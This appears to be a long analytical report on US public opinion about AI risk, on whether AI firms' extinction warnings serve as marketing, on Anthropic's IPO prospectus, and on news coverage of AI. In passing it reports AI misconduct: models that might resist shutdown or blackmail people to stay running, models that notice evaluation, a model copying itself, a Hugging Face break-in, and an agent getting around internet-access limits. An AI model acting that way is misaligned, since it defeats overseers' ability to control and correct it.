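Trump returned to office between the two surveys and championed the AI industry, which may have made Republicans more favourable to AI and Democrats less so. His claim that AI risk is a hoax can't be the cause, because he made it in September, after Rutgers had finished its interviews. The question may also have drawn partisan answers because software has no view of the public interest, so people may have been judging whoever they thought was in charge of it.

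If party leaders do influence opinion, their influence seems weaker on what to do about AI. Among Democrats, 62% supported strict regulation, as did 57% of Republicans, even though Trump opposes it. Polls taken after a politician has spoken can't show whether he changed voters' views or adopted views they already held. A researcher could test this influence more directly by showing half of a sample what Trump says about AI before asking everyone for their views.

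### Real incidents

Incidents give people something specific to picture. Trippenbach and his co-authors note that very few people searched online for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press was reporting on suicides among people who had confided in chatbots. Searches had not risen in the same way after landmark events such as the Bletchley Park summit. Their survey took place less than two months after those press stories, and this timing may have helped the messages about children do well. People in their focus groups repeatedly mentioned two teenagers who had died.

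The break-in at Hugging Face gave people an example of AI acting outside human control. OpenAI disclosed it while Rutgers was still interviewing, so some respondents answered before the news and some after. Comparing the two groups could give a rough idea of the news's effect, but Rutgers' summary doesn't include that comparison.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August in which conservative and liberal men and women registered their reactions to messages about AI as they listened. The firm concluded that one story in favour of safety rules appealed to all of them. It starts with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves on to the Hugging Face break-in, and then turns to future catastrophe. Focus groups are small, and Engagious can't say how much the break-in added because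 participants heard about it as part of a longer story. But the October 2025 survey in which existential risk came last took place nine months before the break-in, and a campaigner who repeated the survey today could describe a real incident.

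## What companies gain and lose by warning

Anthropic's value rose about fivefold between December 2025 and November 2026, a year in which its staff warned that AI could kill everyone. Its revenue grew even faster, which gave investors a simpler reason to pay more. Share prices are therefore a poor guide to whether warnings benefit a company. Companies' decisions are better evidence, because a company gives something up when it postpones a share sale, supports a law or holds back a model.

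### Valuations and sales

If warnings work as advertising, companies that issue them should attract investment. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* argues that portraying AI as powerful and even dangerous helps companies raise money, because it implies that only a few of them can build the technology safely. One of its examples is Amodei, whose company raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion.

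Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) put Anthropic's value at $300 billion. The company's last private funding round before its share sale valued it at $965 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). In November 2026 it sold shares to the public at $83 each. At that price it was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that staff and others have a right to receive, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

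Anthropic's sales grew fast enough that they could explain the whole increase in its valuation. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, compared with $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. In February, investors valued the company at about $83 for each dollar of its 2025 revenue, and by November this had fallen to about $43 for each dollar of revenue over the previous 12 months. Investors usually pay less per dollar of revenue as they expect growth to slow, so the warnings may still have helped by keeping the ratio from falling further.

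The quarterly sales figures are just as hard to interpret. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, which began shortly before Anthropic said that Mythos was too dangerous to sell widely. That timing fits the claim that warnings are advertising, although most customers couldn't buy Mythos. Growth then slowed to 47% in the third quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a detailed review of the company's share prospectus by the blogger thezvi, attributes the slowdown mainly to the products. Customers disliked several of Anthropic's new models, and OpenAI had released an impressive one. The September warnings came too late in the quarter to affect growth much.

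Economists often use an event study to measure how an announcement affects a company's shares. They estimate how the shares normally move with the market, then check whether the shares moved more than that on the day of the announcement. For example, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* reports that Anthropic's shares fell 6.5% on 24 November, when the Nasdaq fell 1.5%. If the shares normally moved in step with the Nasdaq, the other five percentage points would need an explanation specific to Anthropic.

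This method can't measure how Anthropic's share price responded to the September warnings, because the shares weren't publicly traded until 19 November. Anthropic's announcement on 30 November that it would delay its next model would be a better case, but an economist would have only a few days of earlier prices for comparison. OpenAI's leaders also proposed limits on superintelligence that day, which could also have affected the price.

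### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. American companies that sell shares to the public must describe what could harm the investment, and investors can sue if a company leaves out something important. Alarming statements in a prospectus may therefore be there more for legal protection than because executives are afraid.

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing cover risks. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly publish long lists of risks. But SpaceX, which owns xAI and sold shares in June, used only 38 pages. AI is a smaller part of SpaceX's business, since it also launches rockets, but both companies had to follow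 the same rules, so the rules alone don't explain why Anthropic wrote so much more.

Several of the risks concern loss of control. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. It also said its models might resist shutdown or try to blackmail people into keeping them running. In an earlier draft, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that models may notice when someone is evaluating them and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

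Readers of Anthropic's IPO prospectus disagree about whether it contains too much alarm or too little. Boston 25 News describes AI's enormous risk and potential together as, in some ways, the company's main selling point. But thezvi thinks Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound as much like a normal business as possible. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic wrote at length about dangers to shareholders but said little about dangers to everyone else. He wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public.

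The prospectus's wording supports thezvi's view more than the view that the warnings are advertising. Anthropic's sentence about existential risk gives no probability or date, whereas Hubinger and Amodei had been far more specific in September. If Anthropic thought such predictions attracted investors, the prospectus was an obvious place to repeat them. But Anthropic's lawyers might have advised against that, whatever the executives wanted.

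Anthropic also told investors that its position on AI safety could cost it money. It listed "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" among the possible results (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Unlike many of the risks companies list in a prospectus, this one wasn't remote. David Sacks had been attacking Anthropic for a year, and the company had clashed with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

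Other parts of the prospectus suggest that business pressure pushes Anthropic to take dangerous risks. According to thezvi, the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if this failed. In September, Amodei had given this same process as a reason to slow down. David Hsu, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up.

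In the draft prospectus, Anthropic called safety work expensive but didn't say how much it spends on it. Hindustan Times reports that about 6% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. Computing power is an incomplete measure of safety work, because a team that studies a finished model may need far fewer chips than a team that trains a new one. This may be partly why the share sounds low for a company that fears losing control of its products.

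### Why Anthropic sold shares and OpenAI waited

The September warnings didn't prompt Anthropic's share sale. On 1 June, three months before Jacob Coxon resigned, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. OpenAI also filed confidentially that month. The two companies then responded differently to the September alarm.

On 11 September, three days after Coxon resigned, Altman ruled out selling OpenAI shares to the public in 2026. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that he told Fortune it would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety". The delay is hard to explain if Altman thought fear attracted investors. He may have had other reasons for it, and Garfinkle wonders whether executives find it easier to discuss a future apocalypse than present problems. But investors had put more than $180 billion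 into OpenAI, and many of them were waiting for a chance to sell.

Anthropic went ahead with its IPO despite Amodei's call for a slowdown. Two days after the call, *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* (Primack, 2026) cited sources who said the company was still likely to list that year. In November, Anthropic increased the number of shares on offer from 825 million to 980 million and priced them above its planned range of $70 to $78. Demand was clearly strong, though the final valuation was well below the $2 trillion under discussion in early October.

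Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, then lost all of their opening gain within four trading days, closing at $81.91. Investors worried about the cost of building AI and whether its developers would ever make the profits Wall Street expected. At the start of December, Anthropic was trying to recover from a poor first week as a public company, and OpenAI was still private and hoping to list in 2027.

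Some financial analysts treat Anthropic's caution as a reason to value the company less. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) pointed out in June that some investors could discount Anthropic's shares because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests with a wider purpose. After the draft prospectus leaked, Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that misbehaving models raised doubts about whether the company could grow as planned, and that ordinary investors "have every reason to question that path".

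SpaceX raised $75 billion in June at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, and it wrote far fewer pages about risk than Anthropic did. This shows that a company whose business includes AI can raise huge sums without describing catastrophe at such length.

### Forbidden fruit and business software

Critics who think that warning of danger helps sell a product sometimes cite a 1996 study by the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack, which found that a warning label on a violent television programme made people more interested in watching it.

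The study offers very little evidence about business software. A hospital that chooses an unreliable AI agent could expose its patients' records, a more serious harm than an evening wasted on a bad film. Managers also have to justify software purchases to colleagues, and curiosity is a poor reason to buy. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and companies that spend so much can test a model themselves.

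Amodei seems to understand this. Semafor reported in December 2025 that he had said businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. His sales pitch to them is that AI in general is dangerous and Anthropic's AI is safe. Break-ins by Anthropic's own models therefore weaken the claim that its AI is safe, even if they make the models look powerful.

The study is more relevant when a company withholds a product. Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos could have made people want it more, and Altman called the limits fear-based marketing. But Fast Company points out that OpenAI soon released its own security tool and restricted access to that too. Either Altman had decided that the tactic worked, or OpenAI had found the same danger that Anthropic described.

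### What warnings cost the industry

AI is unpopular in the United States, partly because of the companies that make it. Only 26% of voters in an NBC News poll viewed AI positively. Axios notes that this was a worse result than the one for ICE, the agency that carries out deportations. In March 2026, 57% told NBC that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Tangermann (2026) reports in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* that the share of Americans in Pew's surveys who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026.

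Warnings about extinction deserve only part of the blame. Tangermann also lists the effects of AI on jobs, the environment, creativity and human relationships. Executives such as Amodei have also encouraged the fear about jobs, but people can worry about losing their jobs to a chatbot without hearing those warnings.

Several AI chief executives privately told Axios they feared that a wave of hostility could drive a "ban AI" movement before the 2028 election. Their fear suggests that they don't see public alarm as free advertising. Fast Company argues that the companies would do better to emphasise benefits such as earlier cancer detection, and also mentions that someone attacked Altman's home with a Molotov cocktail.

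A single company could still gain from warnings that hurt the industry. For example, a warning from Anthropic might make it look more responsible than its competitors but make voters slightly more hostile to every AI company. Only Anthropic would gain the better reputation, while OpenAI, Google and Meta would share the hostility. This is the most plausible version of the claim that warnings are advertising, and it would also explain why Altman complained about Mythos.

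But Anthropic could bear a large share of the loss. The Tech Portal reports that it has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, and voters are turning against data centres. Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* reports that candidates from both parties had spent more than $35 million on adverts opposing them by August. Nearly 8% of candidates' video adverts mentioned data centres, up from 1% a year earlier. These campaigns were about land, water and electricity prices, not loss of control. They are also evidence against the distraction hypothesis, because electricity bills became an election issue despite years of talk about extinction.

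Warnings can also hurt a company in court. Moran mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy groups accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. It is easier to prove that a company knew about the danger if its chief executive has written essays about it.

### Which laws the companies supported

OpenAI has often asked for regulation in general and resisted particular laws. In May 2023, Altman urged Congress to regulate AI. The next month, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as automatically high-risk, a category that carries strict duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and argued that the federal government should handle the issue.

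In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, which fits its earlier argument about federal responsibility. A national law could protect the public better than varying state laws, or it could replace strict state laws with a milder one. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) links to a column that dismisses the big AI firms' proposals as "tantamount to self-regulation".

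Anthropic's record on California's AI bills is closer to what it says in public, though critics see a pattern there too. In *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, Lansing (2026) writes that the company opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed the "far weaker" SB 53, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. That is slightly unfair, because Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 in July 2024, and after legislators made some of them, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. But he did not fully endorse it, and Anthropic was more enthusiastic about the weaker law.

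SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic already published a safety policy, so the law required little more of it. This matches the former congressional staffer's description of a large company that wants the law to require what it already does. Sacks's fear for start-ups doesn't fit SB 53 as well. The law covers only developers that train extremely large models, so a start-up that builds an app on somebody else's model doesn't have to comply. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

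In *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, Charles Wilcox (2026) makes a different version of the capture claim, accusing Anthropic of using fear to win restrictions on its competitors. He points to Amodei's campaign to limit sales of advanced chips to China, and says Anthropic casts suspicion on open-weight models, which other companies can download and run themselves. The chip limits would mostly hurt Chinese developers and American chipmakers, so they do little to support a claim about start-ups.

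Wilcox has a stronger case on open-weight models. Many small companies depend on them, and a law restricting them could push those companies to pay Anthropic or OpenAI instead. But a company can criticise open-weight models without lobbying for a law against them, and Wilcox doesn't name such a law. Anthropic could also have an honest objection, because a developer can't switch off a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

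Anthropic and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have also funded opposing political groups. Brockman has helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state laws on AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Lansing counts Anthropic's spending on the midterm elections among the company's "power moves".

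These donations make it hard to believe that AI companies are plotting together to win strict rules through fear. If Brockman thought such rules would protect OpenAI from start-ups, he would have little reason to pay for a campaign against them. He gave his own money, though, and his views may differ from Altman's. His donations fit more easily with the third view, that business pressure leads companies to resist rules. Anthropic's donations could reflect sincere concern, a wish to shape the law in its favour, or both.

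### Pauses and broken promises

In late September, OpenAI decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in safety evaluations. The decision helped its main rival, Anthropic. In his review of the prospectus, thezvi judged that Anthropic clearly had the best model available and would keep that lead at least until OpenAI's next releases.

OpenAI could have made the same choice without any fear of extinction, because few customers want an agent that ignores its limits. In August OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and in September it said it would pause more work on its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI could have paused simply to fix embarrassing failures, but the pauses delayed products that investors wanted to see. A company that warned of danger only to attract money would have had a reason to keep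 the pauses short.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it could continue if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Wilcox cites the revised safety commitments as evidence of hypocrisy. They are better evidence for the third view, because competition led Anthropic to weaken a promise, as its critics had predicted.

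On the day the shares began trading, Amodei made a new promise that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required and would not give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. After reading the prospectus, thezvi had concluded that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. But eleven days after listing, the company delayed its next model.

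The cost of the delay is hard to estimate. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion within 12 months under its existing commitments, or more than $1.3 billion a week. Most of its cloud contracts can't be cancelled, so it must pay for the computers whether or not it trains a new model. But it can use them to serve customers or do research during the delay, which probably makes the cost much lower than $1.3 billion a week. The bigger risk is that a competitor releases a better model first.

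The founders would share any loss, because they can't sell their shares for up to a year after the listing. They are also unusually free to accept a loss, because a single special share gives them 50.1% of the vote and impatient shareholders can't outvote them. For the same reason, outside investors can't hold Amodei to his promise if he changes his mind, as Anthropic did in February.

### How the conduct fits each claim

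| Claim | What it predicts | Conduct that fits | Conduct that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings are advertising | Companies stress danger when they want money | Anthropic raised $81.3 billion ten weeks after Amodei's call for a slowdown | Altman postponed OpenAI's listing because of safety, and Anthropic's prospectus left out its staff's most alarming predictions |
| Warnings lead to regulatory capture | Large developers seek rules that burden small ones | Anthropic backed a law requiring much of what it already did, and criticised open-weight models | SB 53 spares start-ups, and Brockman funded opponents of strict state laws |
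| Warnings distract from present harms | Companies discuss the future while resisting rules on current products | OpenAI warned about future AI but sought lighter European rules for existing models | Anthropic told investors about misuse and opposition to data centres, as well as extinction |
| Warnings are sincere | Companies give up money or time for safety | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed its next model | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and still plans to use AI to build better AI |
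| Companies play the danger down | Competition and investors weaken warnings and promises | Anthropic weakened its pledge when rivals were close, and mentioned existential risk only briefly in its prospectus | Amodei called publicly for a slowdown two months before selling shares |

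## How the news covers the risk and whom it quotes

In the two years after ChatGPT's release, news stories about AI's harms mentioned jobs and deception far more often than extinction or loss of control. Reporters often quoted people from technology companies, who had mostly promoted AI's benefits in earlier coverage. By autumn 2026, some company staff were giving the most alarming warnings in the news, but the available studies end too early to show how reporters handled those warnings.

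### How researchers measure coverage

Researchers study the news with content analysis, which means sorting articles into categories and counting them. They choose outlets and dates, and search a database for articles that contain certain words. They then write rules for sorting the articles, such as how to decide whether one mentions a threat to humanity. Usually at least two people apply the rules separately to the same articles, and the researchers calculate how well they agree. A common measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

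The choice of search words can greatly change how many articles a search finds. A University of Nottingham blog post from June 2023 describes a search for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". The search found just over 2,000 in English since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers. An article that warned of robots wiping out humanity would have counted only if it also used the exact phrase "existential risk".

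A content analysis shows what outlets published, but not who read it or what they thought of it. Experiments can test how headlines affect readers. *The next media fueled moral technology panic* combined a content analysis of news about ChatGPT with a repeated survey of the same people, which lets researchers check whether people who saw more of the coverage changed their views more.

### British news in 2018

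The best-known study of AI news, *An Industry-Led Debate*, predates ChatGPT by four years. In it, Brennen and Nielsen examined eight months of coverage in six mainstream British outlets for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), nearly 60% of articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. The products ranged from running shoes to sex robots. Elon Musk was mentioned in 12% of articles.

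A third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. Brennen and his co-authors complained that reporters amplified companies' claims about the value of AI and rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to a problem.

### How often the news mentions extinction

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the broadest measure of news coverage of catastrophic risk. It covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. An OpenAI model summarised the harms in each article and found at least one in 16,312 of them. The table shows how many of those 16,312 mentioned each kind of harm. An article could count in several rows.

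| Harm | Share of articles that reported any harm |
|---|---|
| Economic harm, including job losses | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation, especially in politics | 18.5% |
| Privacy violations | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Abusive, sexual, violent or otherwise dangerous content | 8.3% |
| Existential risk, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental damage | 1.9% |

Copyright belongs to a broader category of legal problems that appeared in 32.9% of the articles. At most 26.6% of the articles mentioned privacy or discrimination, so at least 6.3% mentioned another legal problem, such as copyright or faked evidence. Copyright may therefore have received about as much attention as extinction.

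Most of the AI articles Allaham and colleagues collected reported no harm. Fewer than 3% mentioned existential risk, so readers were much more likely to see a story about what AI could do for them than one about that risk.

These figures are approximate. Nearly three-quarters of the articles the researchers wanted were behind paywalls or no longer available. The model was also much less reliable than the two people who sorted a sample by hand and agreed closely with each other (alpha of 0.97). The researchers reported only categories in which the model found at least 70% of the cases those people had identified, but in some of these categories, more than a third of the cases it included did not belong. They also counted an article with one sentence about extinction the same as an article entirely about it.

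News about AI became more alarming after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI (2024)* found that the share of articles with at least one expression related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warning language became up to three times as common. But the study counted words such as "risk", "harm" and "safe", so the increase could reflect stories about chatbots' mistakes as well as extinction.

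Earlier coverage rarely mentioned catastrophe. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied 208 articles that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five mentioned massive job losses. More than half discussed AI's shortcomings. But a 2017 analysis of 30 years of New York Times coverage, cited in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News (2024)*, had already found growing concern about loss of control in generally optimistic reporting.

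### Countries, politics and opinion pages

In the 27-country study, existential risk appeared most often in Europe and the Middle East, in about 9% of articles that reported a harm, and least often in Africa. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers, looks more closely at six countries, using 12,385 articles from the same period. Economic, social and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of South African articles but 25.1% of Israeli ones. The share of articles covering misuse of AI, including cyberattacks and disinformation, ranged from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia.

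About a fifth of American articles in that study mentioned AI safety failures and limitations. That category includes any system that works badly, so the figure does not measure coverage of loss of control alone. Within the category, left-leaning American outlets mostly complained about problems such as ChatGPT's weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones wrote about AI annihilating humanity or escaping human control.

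Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones across all 27 countries, too (9.1% versus 6.8%). Yet by September 2026, American liberals were much more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. The coverage may have changed after 2024, or people may get their views on AI from sources other than the outlets that share their politics.

The slower loss of control that comes from relying on AI gets little news coverage. In the six-country study, the category that includes over-reliance on AI and loss of human agency was the least common, at 9.3% of articles. Yet in ABC's October 2026 poll, more Americans saw a high risk of this kind of dependence than of extinction.

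Opinion writers may give catastrophe more space than reporters do. *Setting the AI Agenda (2024)* sorted 74 Swedish opinion articles by subject. Nine (12%) were mainly about risk, compared with 16 on ethics, ten on regulation and five on the labour market. One of the nine called the speed of AI development an existential danger, but some of the others may have been about lesser dangers. A fair test would use the same rules to sort news and opinion articles from the same newspapers.

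### Whom reporters quote

German newspapers quoted businesspeople and scientists about equally after ChatGPT's release. *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues) examined 905 articles about text-generating AI that ten newspapers and magazines published between November 2022 and April 2024. Reporters quoted Elon Musk 33 times and Sam Altman 32 times, but most speakers appeared only once.

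That balance hides a shortage of independent technical experts. Among speakers with some expertise in AI, 41% were people who build it, most of them at AI or software companies. Only 20% were people who study how it works. Another 25% commented on its ethics, and about half of those were scientists. Ethicists have plenty to contribute, but they may not be able to tell a reader whether an AI system could really get around the people overseeing it. (One person did the main sorting, and Lüders and colleagues call their results on expertise tentative because a second person's decisions didn't match closely enough.)

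Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that companies had a much larger role in the New York Times's coverage. In a sample of its AI articles from January to March 2024, 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. She also noticed that the newspaper called people from the industry "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". Barakat works for a firm that studies the politics of technology from a critical position, and she doesn't say how many articles she sampled.

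The next table compares these studies with the earlier ones. The 2018 figure for academics comes from the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a follow-up to the British study.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Companies | Researchers and other experts | Government and politicians | Campaigners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen, UK, 2018 | Share of sources | 33% | 17% | 5–6% | – |
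| Vicsek and colleagues, US, 2021–22 | Share of articles citing at least one | 75% | 64% | 17% | 4% |
| Lüders and colleagues, Germany, 2022–24 | Share of speakers quoted | 30% | 30% | 12% | – |
| Barakat, New York Times, 2024 | Share of people quoted | 67% | Part of the other 33% | Part of the other 33% | 3.5% of people mentioned |

The 75% in the second row is the share of articles that quote anyone from a company. It includes an article that quotes one executive and three professors, although only a quarter of that article's sources come from a company, so it isn't comparable with the other company figures. Barakat's 67% is therefore the most striking number. It may be so much higher than the German figure because the leading AI companies are American, or because she included stories about technology companies' lawsuits and other business.

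Campaigners rarely appear in any of the counts. Vicsek and her co-authors found them in eight of 208 articles, and seven of those eight were mainly negative about AI.

Sources and tone were closely linked in that study. Of the 52 articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 12% of the 41 that cited nobody with a stake. This doesn't prove that the sources changed the tone, because a reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the company, while one covering a wrongful arrest will call the victim's lawyer. Reporters could also disagree with their sources. Of the New York Times articles that cited only people with a stake, 38% were still mainly negative, compared with 7% of the Wall Street Journal's.

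The warnings of September 2026 don't fit this pattern, because Amodei and Hubinger have a large stake in AI. A newspaper that quoted only Anthropic's staff that month could have published a very frightening article. Anyone who repeats these studies will need to record what company sources say as well as how often they appear.

### How commerce shapes the coverage

Company announcements are easy to report because they give a journalist something new, a quotation and someone to interview before the deadline. Checking whether a model can resist shutdown takes time, expertise and access to the model, and few newsrooms have all three. Columbia Journalism Review links "breathless" coverage of ChatGPT in its first six months to falling advertising revenue, smaller newsrooms and the need to attract readers from search engines. Those pressures favour stories that people will click on, whether they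 promise a cure for cancer or warn of the end of the world.

Companies can also choose which reporters get interviews or early access to a model, so reporters have a reason to stay on good terms with them. This doesn't always produce friendly coverage, because reporters can get stories like Axios's November report on employees' safety fears by talking to staff without the company's help.

Much of the alarming news of 2026 still began with company statements, including the disclosures of the break-ins and Amodei's call for a slowdown. Researchers who counted that autumn's articles might find as many about company announcements as in 2018, but with very different contents.

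Some publishers have financial ties to AI companies. In May 2024 News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, agreed to license its articles to OpenAI. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft five months earlier for using its articles without permission. A licensing deal could make editors gentler with a business partner, and a lawsuit could make them harsher or lead them to cover copyright more.

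None of these studies tests whether that happens. Simply comparing the two newspapers would be misleading, because the Journal was already the most favourable of Vicsek's three newspapers in 2021–22, about two years before the News Corp deal. In that period, 58% of its articles were mainly positive, compared with 38% at the Times. A researcher would have to compare each newspaper's coverage before and after its deal, and check whether newspapers without deals changed in the same way.

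AI companies also compete with publishers for readers. According to *The AI stories we tell (2026)*, Reuters Institute research found that 6% of people use AI for news every week, twice as many as a year earlier. This competition gives publishers, even publishers that sell articles to AI companies, a commercial reason to dislike chatbots.

### Do reporters believe too much or too little?

Critics accuse journalists of opposite mistakes. Jones complains that they repeat round numbers from executives and researchers, such as a 10% or 20% chance of extinction, and "seldom ask for evidence". He says some reporters who interviewed Coxon simply looked aghast. Others, including Scott Alexander, object when journalists treat sincere warnings as a corporate sales pitch.

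Research gives some support to a broader version of Jones's complaint. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen reviews studies of AI news and concludes that coverage tends to follow industry sources and often takes their claims at face value. He co-wrote the 2018 British study, but he also cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive evaluations of AI. However, this evidence is mostly about promises of what AI will do. Reporters who believe those promises too easily may also be too quick to believe that AI will kill everyone, but none of these studies tested that.

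Jones's description has clear exceptions. The Los Angeles Times asked in a headline whether there was really a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, and Scripps News asked sceptics such as Heidy Khlaaf and Eric Xing about the catastrophic predictions. But another Scripps story got Hubinger's estimate backwards, so Scripps repeated the number without checking it properly.

A related complaint is that journalists cover little except doom. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes the media in 2023 as "flooded with doomsday scenarios" and points to a Time cover that June about the end of humanity. The 27-country study doesn't support this claim about AI news in general, since over 90% of the articles about harm didn't mention existential risk. But that figure is an average over nearly three years, so it could hide a few weeks of heavy doomsday coverage.

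The opposite complaint, that reporters dismiss safety warnings as publicity, is harder to assess. Examples are easy to find, such as Parmy Olson's column on doomsday hype as marketing, but several of the best-known ones are opinion pieces. The studies sorted articles by the harms they mentioned, the people they quoted or how positive they were. None counted how often an article attributed a warning to what the speaker stood to gain. Vicsek and her co-authors found a few articles from 2021–22 that said hype attracts investment, so some reporters were already suspicious of companies' motives when the companies were making promises rather than giving warnings.

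Both complaints can be true of the same article. A reporter can quote Hubinger's 10% and add that Anthropic is about to sell shares, without asking how he arrived at the number. Readers then have a frightening figure and a reason to distrust it, but nothing to help them judge whether it is right.

*Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester study, suggests that newspapers can help AI companies without praising their products. It found that between June 2020 and September 2023, reporters at the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo were less prone to hype than critics often claim. They commonly compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change, but they also presented its arrival as inevitable. João Magalhães, one of the researchers, argues that presenting AI as inevitable served big technology companies' interests, and that papers should have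 given more space to people who want to resist the technology. An alarming article can still give readers the impression that nobody could stop AI, which is close to Amodei's claim that a halt is infeasible.

The most recent articles in any of these studies date from October 2024, almost two years before Coxon resigned. To test the complaints about coverage in autumn 2026, researchers could collect every article that mentioned Hubinger's estimate and record whether each one explained his reasoning, quoted an expert who disagreed or mentioned Anthropic's share sale.

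## How far motives should count, and whether they displace evidence

When a news story reports Evan Hubinger's 10% estimate alongside Anthropic's share sale, readers have to decide how much the sale should count against the estimate. It should count for something, because people who profit from a warning might give it whether or not the danger is real. But in nearly every case, a motive can at most make the warning useless as evidence of danger, and it doesn't show that AI is safe.

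### When a speaker's interest is relevant

An ad hominem argument attacks the person who makes a claim instead of the claim itself. It is a fallacy when the attack is irrelevant to whether the claim is true. Suppose Dario Amodei argues from instrumental convergence that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to avoid being switched off. Anyone can examine that reasoning, and his shares in Anthropic don't affect whether it is sound. But if he says that an unreleased model copied itself to another machine, outsiders have to rely on his word, so it makes sense to ask what he gains by saying so.

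The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what qualified people think of their competence, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Under Goldman's rule about interests, a layperson is justified in trusting one expert more than another if she has excellent evidence that the other is biased, no such evidence about the first, and no other reason to prefer either. The dispute over AI rarely meets those conditions. Amodei sells AI and Jensen Huang sells the chips it runs on, so a listener can't choose between them by asking which one has a stake. *Living with Ignorance*, a book chapter, examines whether people can still rationally rely on testimony when all of the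 experts may have biases or competing interests, and suggests that this is the usual situation.

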